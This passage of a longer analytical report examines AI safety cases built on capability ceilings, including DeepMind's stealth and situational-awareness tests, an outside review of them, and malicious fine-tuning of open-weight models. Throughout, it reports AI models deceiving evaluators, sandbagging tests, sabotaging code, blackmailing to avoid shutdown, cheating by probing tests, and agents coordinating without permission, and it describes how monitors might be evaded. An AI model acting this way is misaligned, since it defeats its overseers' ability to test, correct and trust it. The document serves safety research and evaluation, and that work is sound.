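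If each of the three factors were 10%, the risk from scheming would be 0.1%. But the formula leaves out harm from misaligned models that don't scheme. If the chance of that harm were 1%, the total risk would be about 1.1%, and eliminating the risk from scheming would only reduce it to 1%.

The paper acknowledges that somebody could secretly train a model to insert flaws into code under certain conditions, and that the model would need no plan of its own. A developer relying on a model's inability to scheme therefore also needs, for example, evidence that nobody tampered with the training data or that the model couldn't do serious damage even after such training.

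To assess harm inability, evaluators draw a graph of the capabilities that could lead to harm, with arrows showing which depend on or influence others. They design tasks for each capability, estimate the model's chance of success, and combine the estimates into a probability that it could cause the harm. Balesni and colleagues note that in practice evaluators usually skip the graph and the probabilities.

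Drawing the graph would expose whether evaluators assume that a harm requires several capabilities together or just one of them. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a model has enough situational awareness and, independently, a 25% chance that it has enough stealth. If the harm requires both, the chance that the model has what it needs is 7.5%. If either is enough, the chance is 47.5%. The test results are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the evaluators' theory of how the harm happens.

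The tests also have to cover every capability on the graph. If some capabilities have no test, poor results on the existing tests must reliably predict poor results on the missing ones. A capability index requires the same inference, which has the same weaknesses here.

A model might also fail tests on purpose. A developer who has shown that a model can't scheme can infer that it isn't deliberately failing its other tests. But the developer can't use that argument to defend the scheming tests themselves, because a model that could scheme might have deliberately failed those too. Balesni and colleagues suggest addressing this with fine-tuning, as Goemans and colleagues do for cyberattack tests, but add that it works only if the model can't resist the training.

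They tried both inability arguments on an imaginary agent that prepares training data inside an AI company and can do tasks that take an engineer six to eight hours. They expected leading developers to have such agents by early 2026, which was about right, given METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6. In the example, the agent passes most tests of visible scheming and completes about half of its simulated sabotage attempts, so neither argument holds. They invented these results, but the choice shows that they did not expect the arguments to hold for long.

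### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a scheming inability argument for a real model in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). In outline, it runs:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm in its deployment, even if it were misaligned.

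The argument is about models that Google DeepMind uses internally, where the company considers three threats most important: sabotage of code, research, and people's decisions. The company sets a high bar for stealth because it compares the models with employees, and ordinary oversight would stop most employees.

Eleven tests measure situational awareness. In most of them, the model can finish its task only if it notices that its own settings are holding it back and changes them. Five tests measure stealth, including skills such as evading a monitor, hiding a forbidden action afterwards, exploiting gaps in occasional inspections and influencing a person's decision without arousing suspicion.

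Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly enough on their tests for Phuong and colleagues to conclude that it was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. They expected this conclusion to hold for its immediate successors over about four months. But in the test of influencing decisions, current models swayed people without being detected between 35% and 56% of the time.

Google DeepMind repeated most of the tests on a version of Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, counting four stealth tests instead of five. The model solved three of the 11 awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests. The company judged these results broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, with gains on a few awareness tests and a much lower score on one stealth test.

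### How six outsiders reviewed it

*Lessons from External Review* describes how a team of six examined the argument, each working about one day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method for breaking a case into claims, arguments and evidence and then looking for "defeaters", or reasons a step might fail. Each member read the paper alone before the group discussed it, to avoid groupthink. The team then built its own model of the system, worked out how it might cause harm, checked the cited literature and wrote three counter-cases. Following Leveson's advice, the reviewers aimed to show that the system was unsafe.

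The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. Phuong clarified the intended main claim before the project began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft, though the review includes no reply. But Phuong and colleagues had already raised many of the review's objections themselves, so the disagreement is often about whether an admitted weakness is acceptable.

The cited literature shows that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that "basic" awareness is the minimum for severe harm. The reviewers concluded that Cotra's essay supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but doesn't specify how much or how to measure it. They also pointed out that Phuong and colleagues cite Ngo, Chan and Mindermann for the importance of awareness and leave out the failures that don't require it. Other papers on the list measure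 awareness and find that it seems to increase with model size, without identifying a level at which danger begins.

This objection is sound but has limited effect. A model with no idea that it has overseers can't plan to deceive them. But real models have some awareness of their overseers, so a developer who argues that a model has too little to plan deception has to specify how much would be enough.

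### Harm with one ability or neither

If severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one of them. If either can be enough, the developer has to show that the model lacks both. If harm can happen without either, no test for them can rule it out. The reviewers recommended that Google DeepMind try to show that the model lacks both, and described four broad routes to harm that cast doubt on its original claim.

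| Route | Situational awareness | Stealth | Reviewers' view of plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safeguards, and a later model exploits the gaps | Probably needed | Generally not needed | Low to moderate, and rising |
| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their own systems | Not needed | Not needed | High without strong oversight |
| A misaligned model acts directly | Partly supplied by the deployment | Partly supplied by the deployment | Low to medium–high, depending on the harm |
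| An employee gives a model too much access | Helpful | Helpful | Moderate |

These ratings are the judgment of a small team without access to Google's systems, so they are better evidence that a route exists than of how likely it is. The routes also differ in how much they weaken the company's argument.

The reviewers describe a model that could act stealthily without situational awareness because it gets the facts it needs from its instructions, stored notes or earlier work. This is a serious objection because companies routinely give agents such information to make them useful. Google DeepMind could answer that a model able to use these facts is situationally aware by definition. The tests would then have to supply the same facts and let them build up over many sessions, as they would in practice. The reviewers found that the tests mostly used a single session and a narrow set of tasks.

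Their case that a model could cause harm with awareness but without stealth is less convincing. They suggest that it could persuade staff to relax oversight, or work openly with people who want the harm. But persuading staff to drop a safeguard would usually mean hiding the reason, which is a kind of stealth. Working openly with people who want the harm is closer to misuse than to scheming.

A better objection is that a model may not need *top human-level* stealth. It can make changes faster than people can check them, and each change can look harmless on its own. People may also trust it more than they would a new colleague, or relax their checks to save money. Phuong and colleagues had listed most of these possibilities. If overseers examine only a fraction of a model's work, an average employee's skill at concealment might be enough. The company's comparison with employees holds only if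 it watches its models at least as closely as its staff, and the paper doesn't describe the oversight in enough detail to tell whether it does.

The comparison also shows that the inability argument depends partly on the quality of the monitoring, not only on the model's limits. A model needs only enough stealth to evade whoever is watching, and one of the reviewers' early notes observes that it would need none without effective monitoring. The claim that a model is too clumsy to escape notice would therefore fail if somebody ran the model unmonitored.

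Employee error and over-reliance on AI can cause harm without either ability. The reviewers also cite software failures at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, where a single disastrous change passed ordinary checks. These cases refute the company's claim that a misaligned model "could not cause severe harm", because that wording covers harm by any means. They don't refute the narrower claim that severe harm *through scheming* requires both abilities. They also don't show that deliberate sabotage is easy, because most faulty changes do little damage and a saboteur would have to find one that does a great deal and still passes review.

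The reviewers overstate the company's position in one place. They write that it requires top-human levels of both stealth and awareness, but it requires only basic awareness. This error doesn't affect their main objections.

### What the argument leaves unstated

Much of the trouble is that the paper's main claim covers all severe harm from a misaligned model, while the body is about scheming. Phuong and colleagues seem to have intended this, assuming that oversight would stop a misaligned model whether or not it schemed, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

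The paper doesn't precisely define "internal deployment". It could mean use by a limited number of researchers at Google DeepMind, or use across all of Google, a company of about 185,000 people whose software runs on billions of devices. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "the model" meant the trained network alone or the network with its tools, memory and permissions. The tests mostly examined the network, but the harm would come from the whole system.

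In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues, including some of the same people, narrowed the claim to one about a Gemini 2.5 coding agent deliberately sabotaging one company's code. They divided awareness into three parts: knowing facts about language models and their deployment, relating those facts to a goal, and actively looking for information about the current deployment. They explicitly assumed that these three parts define awareness completely, but recorded the objection that a model without awareness could still cause harm. The narrower claim is easier to test, but it covers little.

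### What the tests can establish

The tests provide less evidence than one would expect from their number. The reviewers found that nine of the 11 awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a setting to finish its task, and they counted about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they thought that only two meaningfully supported the company's conclusion and that two others gave weak evidence against it.

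Failing several tests is weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous awareness if the tests overlap. Suppose we initially think a model is as likely as not to be dangerously aware, and that a dangerously aware model would fail any one test half the time. If the model failed 11 independent tests, the chance that it was dangerously aware would drop to about 0.05%. If the 11 tests overlapped so much that they provided only as much evidence as three independent ones, the chance would be about 11%.

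A model can also fail these tests for other reasons. It may understand its situation but lack the persistence or skill with tools to change a setting, and a developer could later fix that without making it any more aware. One of the stealth tests requires long-term strategy, so a model that plans poorly would do badly on it however good it was at hiding. A model might also fail deliberately. The reviewers wrote that the company had not used any technique to rule this out or offered any argument against it, although Phuong and colleagues had listed it as a limitation.

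The reviewers judged that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do well on these tests, but only weakly support the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. They decided against giving numerical estimates because these would have been too subjective.

They also doubt that any test of behaviour could be enough. Safety engineers in other industries often require a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at its tests. By the 3/N rule, even if the model had failed all 50, that would exclude only success rates above about 6%. Excluding rates above one in a billion would take three billion attempts, all of them failures. This is a high standard for any software, but it is reasonable to apply it to a claim that a model "could not" cause severe harm.

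Google DeepMind has since given these abilities a larger role in its decisions. Its September 2025 framework described the misalignment thresholds as illustrations and attached no rules for accepting risk. The version of 17 April 2026 sets a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, above which misalignment risks "may begin to arise". Once a model reaches that level, Google DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk internal uses. A model that reaches none of the framework's levels counts as an acceptable risk.

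The new level requires only enough stealth to evade "basic oversight mechanisms", a much lower bar than the best human concealment. The company had used similar wording for its exploratory threshold in 2025, alongside the higher bar in its threat modelling. The lower bar suits a warning better because it leaves some room before severe harm becomes possible. But a developer that uses it to decide which models need no further assessment still relies on tests that the reviewers considered weak evidence.

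### Misaligned behaviour in small models

Models don't need much ability to behave badly. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers said that AI should rule over people. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reports the same effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters after training on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance.

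A model of that size can barely hold a conversation, let alone take over a company. It also appears to know little about its circumstances. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open-weight models could tell test conversations from real ones, and those with 2 billion parameters or fewer did little better than guessing. Since a model this small can still have bad tendencies, misaligned behaviour doesn't require situational awareness, planning or stealth. Researchers caused the misalignment in these small models on purpose, so the experiments don't show how often a model would acquire such tendencies by accident.

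Large models also misbehave without anyone training them to. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated tester tried to provoke them. Some of this was role-play, in which a model recognised that the scenario was fictional and acted the part of a dangerous AI. In other cases a model pursued its goal too hard and ignored limits that the instructions only implied. This tendency seemed to be stronger in more capable models, and Gemini 3 models showed noticeably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models.

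*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes experiments in which leading models, not only Google's, sabotaged code, helped with fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. Some of the same researchers had previously reported that models blackmailed a user in a test to avoid being shut down.

None of this shows that the models could cause severe harm. To do that, a model has to succeed at something damaging in a setting where people may resist. Google DeepMind relied on this distinction when outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. The company accepted that users might encounter deceptive behaviour in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

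That response is reasonable if the inability claim is true, but it makes the claim more important. Once testers have seen a model deceive people, the developer can no longer argue that it has no tendency to do so, and the case for safety depends entirely on the model being bad at deception. Other testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, though it didn't consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage.

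### Awareness and model size

A limit on model size or general capability would help if situational awareness rose predictably with either. Most recent measurements concern one part of situational awareness, the ability to recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. According to *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), the earlier study found that this ability rose with model size in a regular mathematical relationship called a power law.

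The later experiments found a much weaker relationship between a model's size and its ability to tell tests from real use. Nayan and colleagues measured this ability with a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The score rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family, as much as making a model about 5 to 270 times larger would at that rate. Training to reason at length made no reliable difference. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. At the same rate, a model would need about 32 times as many parameters to close that gap.

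Some of the apparent awareness was only sensitivity to format. When Nayan and colleagues put some real requests in the style of a benchmark and some test questions in a casual style, the best score fell to 0.622. The score of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters fell from 0.676 to 0.508, so the model had mostly been recognising the style. Familiarity with published tests can also look like awareness. The power-law study left out Qwen models because their results were unusual, and it linked those results to earlier reports that such models had seen benchmark questions in training.

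However, a small model can fail a test and still contain the relevant information. Nayan and colleagues also looked for signs of recognition in the models' internal activity, mainly in Gemma models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. From that activity, they could separate test prompts from real ones almost perfectly (a score above 0.98), even after rewording the prompts in ways that pushed the models' own answers below chance. More training might teach such a model to use the information, which is a problem for any safety case based on what a model does when asked.

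Recognising a test also affected behaviour in different ways. One 8-billion-parameter model firmly refused 16.5% of requests presented as real and 10.7% of the same requests presented as hypothetical. Across 35 models, telling the model that the situation was real or that someone would grade the answer reduced harmful compliance by about five percentage points on average. Nayan and colleagues compared 15 pairs of awareness measures and found a significant correlation in only one. If awareness is several loosely connected abilities, there is no single level of "basic situational awareness" for a model to reach.

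### Whether the strongest models still fall short

The published results for Gemini mostly support Google DeepMind's view that its models lack the prerequisites, at least up to early 2026. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in machine-learning research and misalignment but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold. A model card in ConductAtlas's archive lists both of the company's older misalignment levels as not reached. These results provide little evidence about the newer Gemini 4 generation. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the latest version of the Gemini 4 Argon card to 13 October 2026.

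Results from other companies' models make it hard to keep claiming that a model lacks situational awareness. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by probing METR's final tests. To do this, it had to understand that there was a test, connect this fact to a goal and look for more information, which are the three parts of Barrett and colleagues' definition of situational awareness. Kaplan reported that Claude Fable 5.2 was the most likely of four recent Claude models to recognise a test. The claim that a model cannot plan strategically is also weak, because the best agents can now complete software tasks that take a person a working week.

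The last requirement is stealth. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic claimed, based on three kinds of sabotage test, that its model had "weak deception capabilities on complex tasks", but said it was not highly confident that it had brought out the model's full ability. Its later results for Mythos 5.1 on covert side tasks are less reassuring. However, the agents in METR's early-2026 study could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation.

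On that evidence, the strongest models of early 2026 had not reached top human-level stealth, though later ones have moved closer to it. An argument like Google DeepMind's depends on showing that a model lacks at least one of two abilities, stealth or situational awareness. If these models already have basic situational awareness, the missing ability has to be stealth, which a model would have most reason to hide from its testers.

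## Capability gained after the assessment

If a model lacks stealth when its developer tests it, someone may later find a way to give it that ability. The argument for a ceiling requires the model's capability to stay below the ceiling under the best elicitation anyone could manage, but testers can only use the methods they have at the time. Better methods can make a model more capable without any change to its weights, so an assessment that was correct when the developer made it could be wrong within months.

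Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques applied after the initial training run, such as better prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work, for instance by splitting a task into parts). They compared these techniques by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with C operations does as well with a technique as a model trained with C′ operations does without it, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

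Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of the compute used to train the original model. Gains of this size are a problem for compute thresholds. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but a technique with a gain of 5 would make it perform as well on the task it targets as a model trained with 2 × 10^25.

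Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that researchers tend to publish comparisons that make their own methods look good. Many of the gains were narrow. For example, a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Developers now build some of these techniques into training, most obviously step-by-step reasoning, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to how much a 2026 model can still gain.

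### Prompts, tools and scaffolding

Scaffolding can still make a large difference to recent models' scores. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models the same general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and reading files, under three scaffolds. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, excluding runs that hit a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduced the gap to 14 points. Part of the gap may come from the tools, because the simplest scaffold used a different set. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points.

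Among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from scaffolding on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that scaffolding would matter less for more capable models. Coding results collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) seem to fit the prediction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while results for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The later models had less room to improve, so this is weak evidence that scaffolding has stopped mattering.

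These comparisons probably overstate the danger for a careful developer, who would try several scaffolds and use the best result. A safety case depends on how much later methods add to that result. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that a small, general change to the instructions improved an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, even in environments other than the one that prompted the change. The improved agent used more tokens, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it was using its information better or computing for longer, but in either case the baseline agent had not shown everything the model could do.

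A stronger model can also build the scaffold for a weaker one. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had leading models write software to help GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. The leading models were given 5% of the questions, with answers, and could revise their software any number of times. With the best software, the small model's average score on the full test rose from 0.49 to 0.91 without retraining.

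Most of the gain came from ordinary code that took over reasoning the small model did unreliably. On one of the four benchmarks, the code exploited regularities in how the questions had been written. So the small model hadn't become much better at understanding people. An attacker would care only about what the whole system can do, but would rarely have a set of solved examples for a new kind of crime. GPT-5.4-mini also gained more than the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is more worrying for a capability ceiling. If this holds generally, the weak models most likely to fall below the ceiling are also the ones with the most to gain.

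### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and a developer that publishes weights has to expect other people to try it. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to try to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

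The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find deliberate errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises. They left out AI self-improvement, the other hazard in OpenAI's framework, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and that a little extra training wouldn't change this.

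They compared the result with o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level in both fields. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the rest. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a rival open-weight model. In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The model scored below o3, and neither could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

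Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused and the fine-tuned one rarely chose to browse. The fine-tuned model failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. This is some of the better evidence for a capability ceiling, because a general weakness limited a specific hazard and specialised training didn't overcome it. But a later method that fixed the general weakness would probably make the model better at hacking too.

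According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. The card also describes the scores on the hacking exercises as probable lower bounds, since better scaffolding could raise them substantially. Applying a capability ceiling requires an upper bound, which these scores don't provide. Wallace and colleagues give other reasons why they might have fallen short of the worst case, for example that their training sets were fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.

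OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. It said it didn't ask them to repeat the fine-tuning because that would have taken too many resources. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as most urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the most urgent. For instance, it added training data on finding errors in protocols and a new test whose questions were not available online.

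METR (2025) considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the other, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model as High, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see how the model scored but not how close it came to failing. METR also notes that its review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology company might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and publish the result, which other people could then misuse.

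### Longer computation

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether more computation per answer would help. Taking the most common of many independent answers didn't improve results on a multiple-choice test of practical biology knowledge. In cybersecurity, letting the model propose several next steps and choose the best one added no more than four percentage points.

Davidson and colleagues had found a much larger effect in programming. A 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode, a code-writing system, beat a 9-billion-parameter version when the smaller one had a million attempts at each problem and the larger one had a thousand. A computer can run each program on test cases and discard the failures, but nobody can check a million laboratory plans so easily. Extra computation should therefore help most with hazards where success is easy to recognise, such as breaking into a computer. Even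 there, Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 tries at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can test it again when better methods appear, then restrict or withdraw it if necessary. Once a company has published the weights, it can still repeat the tests but can do very little about the results, because other people already have copies. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for a model with published weights needs more foresight and more comprehensive risk models.

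The developer also doesn't know what other people have done to the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist that covers safety tests after changes such as distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. It includes a warning that safety properties do not automatically carry over to modified versions. The checklist would help honest developers who build on open models, but someone who modifies a model to cause harm is unlikely to fill it in.

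One reply is that old open-weight models matter less as better ones appear, because attackers will switch to the better ones. OpenAI relied partly on a comparison with existing open models when it argued that gpt-oss added little to the risk they already posed. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could gradually reach a dangerous level. Unlike comparing each model with its predecessors, a fixed ceiling would prevent this.

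### A weak model combined with a safe one

Two models could be dangerous together even if one developer has correctly shown that its model is too weak to cause serious harm, and another has correctly shown that its much stronger model always refuses harmful requests. Many harmful tasks consist of difficult parts that look innocent and easy parts that are obviously harmful. The strong model will do the difficult parts because they look innocent, and the weak model can do the rest.

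Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested the effect of combining models on several tasks, including writing working programs with a deliberate security flaw. On the programming task, Llama 2 70B, a weak open-weight model, succeeded at most about 3% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus never did. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Splitting the task into parts and giving them all to the same model didn't produce this effect, so the gain came from combining the models. The gain was smaller with Mistral 7B, another weak model, which succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus.

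The exact rates are uncertain because a language model wrote the problems and another graded the answers. The weak and strong models tested are also old, but the principle doesn't depend on them, and success generally increased when either was stronger. The weak model matters most when an attacker wants to automate the work, because a person who can do the easy, harmful part by hand needs only the strong model.

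A ceiling applied to one model at a time misses this danger. The danger depends on the best combination of models an attacker can put together, which can become more capable whenever any company releases a new model. A weak model could therefore become dangerous without being changed, and its developer might have no way of knowing. The strong model's developer might not notice either, because each request looks harmless. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test models in combination, and keep testing for as long as a model is in use.

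The gpt-oss reviewers recommended estimating the combined performance of open and closed models, which could have shown how well an open model handles the tasks that closed models refuse. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused its harmless proxy tasks, so the estimate would have revealed little about malicious ones. This is a reasonable objection to that test, but it leaves the danger from combining models unmeasured.

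### Copies that share their work

Copies of a single model can also achieve more together than separately. Suppose a project requires ten discoveries, and each copy has a 20% chance of making any one of them. One copy working alone has about a one in ten million chance of making all ten. For 20 copies that don't communicate, the chance that at least one finishes is only about one in 500,000. If the copies share every discovery, there is a 99% chance that at least one copy makes any given discovery, and an 89% chance that the group completes the project.

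In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated without permission. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

Adding copies doesn't help if one of the ten discoveries is beyond all of them. Copies also need skill to organise their work. In Starace's experiment, dividing the harder tasks between a planner, a worker and a reviewer gave better results than a simple loop for Anthropic's models, but not for Google's or OpenAI's. Still, a score for one agent can support a ceiling only if the agent works alone. Otherwise the developer has to test groups or show that the agents can't communicate. The second option is a control argument, because it depends on the barriers between agents.

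### How long a safety case should last

A developer can prepare for later gains by leaving a margin below the ceiling, which Davidson and colleagues call a safety buffer. Suppose a model is 20 index points below the ceiling. Better tools give it a one-off gain of 8 points, and better methods add 6 points a year. It reaches the ceiling after

(20 − 8) / 6 = 2 years.

These numbers are only an illustration, and modest changes to them make a large difference:

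| Assumption | One-off gain | Yearly gain | Time to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 6 | 2 years |
| Methods improve faster | 8 | 9 | 16 months |
| A newly discovered hazard lowers the ceiling by 5 points | 8 | 6 | 14 months |
| Tools help more | 14 | 6 | 1 year |
| Tools help more and methods improve faster | 14 | 9 | 8 months |

A review every six months would come in time in all five cases, but a yearly review would be four months late in the last. If people can retrain the model, the margin could disappear at once, since index scores rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss. The calculation also assumes the starting score is right, but a model may underperform in tests.

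Because an average can hide a gain in one dangerous ability, each review should repeat the hazard-specific tests as well as the general ones.

If a model's weights are open, the margin has to last as long as people might use the model. To stay below the ceiling for ten years under the original assumptions, a model would have to start 68 points below it. By comparison, 44 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's public index. Gains from a fixed set of weights would probably slow down well before ten years, but a developer can't know in advance when.

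Six months between reviews seems a sensible default for a near-frontier model that its developer still controls. METR's forecast for OpenAI's models covered about the same period. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra warned developers who rely on secure test environments that "your agents are going to be much more capable in six months". A model with a wide margin and few affordances could reasonably go longer between reviews.

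Some events should reopen a safety case before the next scheduled review. Goemans and colleagues want developers to watch for new kinds of attack and to have a written procedure for revising the case. When METR extended its conclusion about GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on finding no "risk-critical changes" to affordances, architecture or training incentives. A change in any of these would be a good reason to reopen the case, as would a new way for agents to communicate or the release of a stronger model that attackers could combine with the old one. The clearest reason would be an outsider getting a much better result from the model than its developer did, because the original tests would then have missed the model's best performance.

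Many of these changes happen outside the model under review. METR's *Progress Report* for September to November (2025) sets out a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, then combine the results into an industry-wide assessment. This should make it easier to notice risks from several models or many agents working together. But the plan covers only loss of control, so somebody else would have to look for combinations that help people misuse models.

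## Serious harm from weak or narrow models

Retraining, better tools and stronger partners can all make a weak model dangerous after its developer has assessed it. A weak system that could cause severe harm without any such change would be a stronger objection to the universal claim. To be a counterexample, the system must be weak in general capability, cause severe harm, and be one that a capability ceiling would have allowed. Scientific models that do one job very well might qualify, as might unreliable systems with authority over people and chatbots with hundreds of millions of users.

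### Narrow scientific models

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses software called MegaSyn to suggest molecules that might make good drugs. The software normally uses toxicity data to avoid molecules with dangerous side effects. After the organizers of a security conference asked how such software could be misused, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the company had it look for toxic molecules instead, and published the result in 2022. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software produced 40,000 substances in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules that might be toxic. Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

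MegaSyn has very little general capability. It can't hold a conversation, plan a day's work or use a web browser. It would score near zero on most of the benchmarks in a capability index, so a regulator who cleared every model below some index score would have cleared it.

But the experiment harmed nobody. The team made none of the molecules, and a prediction that a molecule is toxic can be wrong. Turning a design into a weapon takes chemists, equipment, controlled materials and a way to reach victims, and MegaSyn supplies none of these. Attackers may not be short of designs anyway. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and plenty of money, and it used a nerve agent known since the 1930s. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, well below the 100 deaths that Google DeepMind's outside reviewers took as their lowest threshold. A list of 40,000 alternatives would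 not have helped the cult much, since it struggled with an agent that was already known.

Like the argument from resistance, this reply is weaker when a person can supply the skills the model lacks. A state laboratory already has the chemists and the equipment, so it needs practically no general capability from a design model. In that case, the public is protected because few such laboratories want to do this and because they have little to gain from new designs while the old ones work.

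Biology gives more reason for concern, since a pathogen can spread on its own and a change to its design could have a larger effect. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts from universities, industry and government disagreed at a meeting about which models were most worrying. Several worried most about general language models, which can give more people the knowledge to do harm. Others worried about biological design tools, which may "raise the ceiling on what sophisticated actors can do". A limit on general capability addresses the concern about language models but does almost nothing about biological design tools.

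Assessments of these tools therefore look at what each one does. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier index, made with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, that covered 57 leading tools. That index rated 13 tools "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing case-by-case follow-up), while the other 29 fell in neither group. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, calls design tools a "different threat surface" from language models. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies, similarly separates tools that contribute to biological design or engineering from those that only classify samples or check quality. A general score would not show any of these distinctions.

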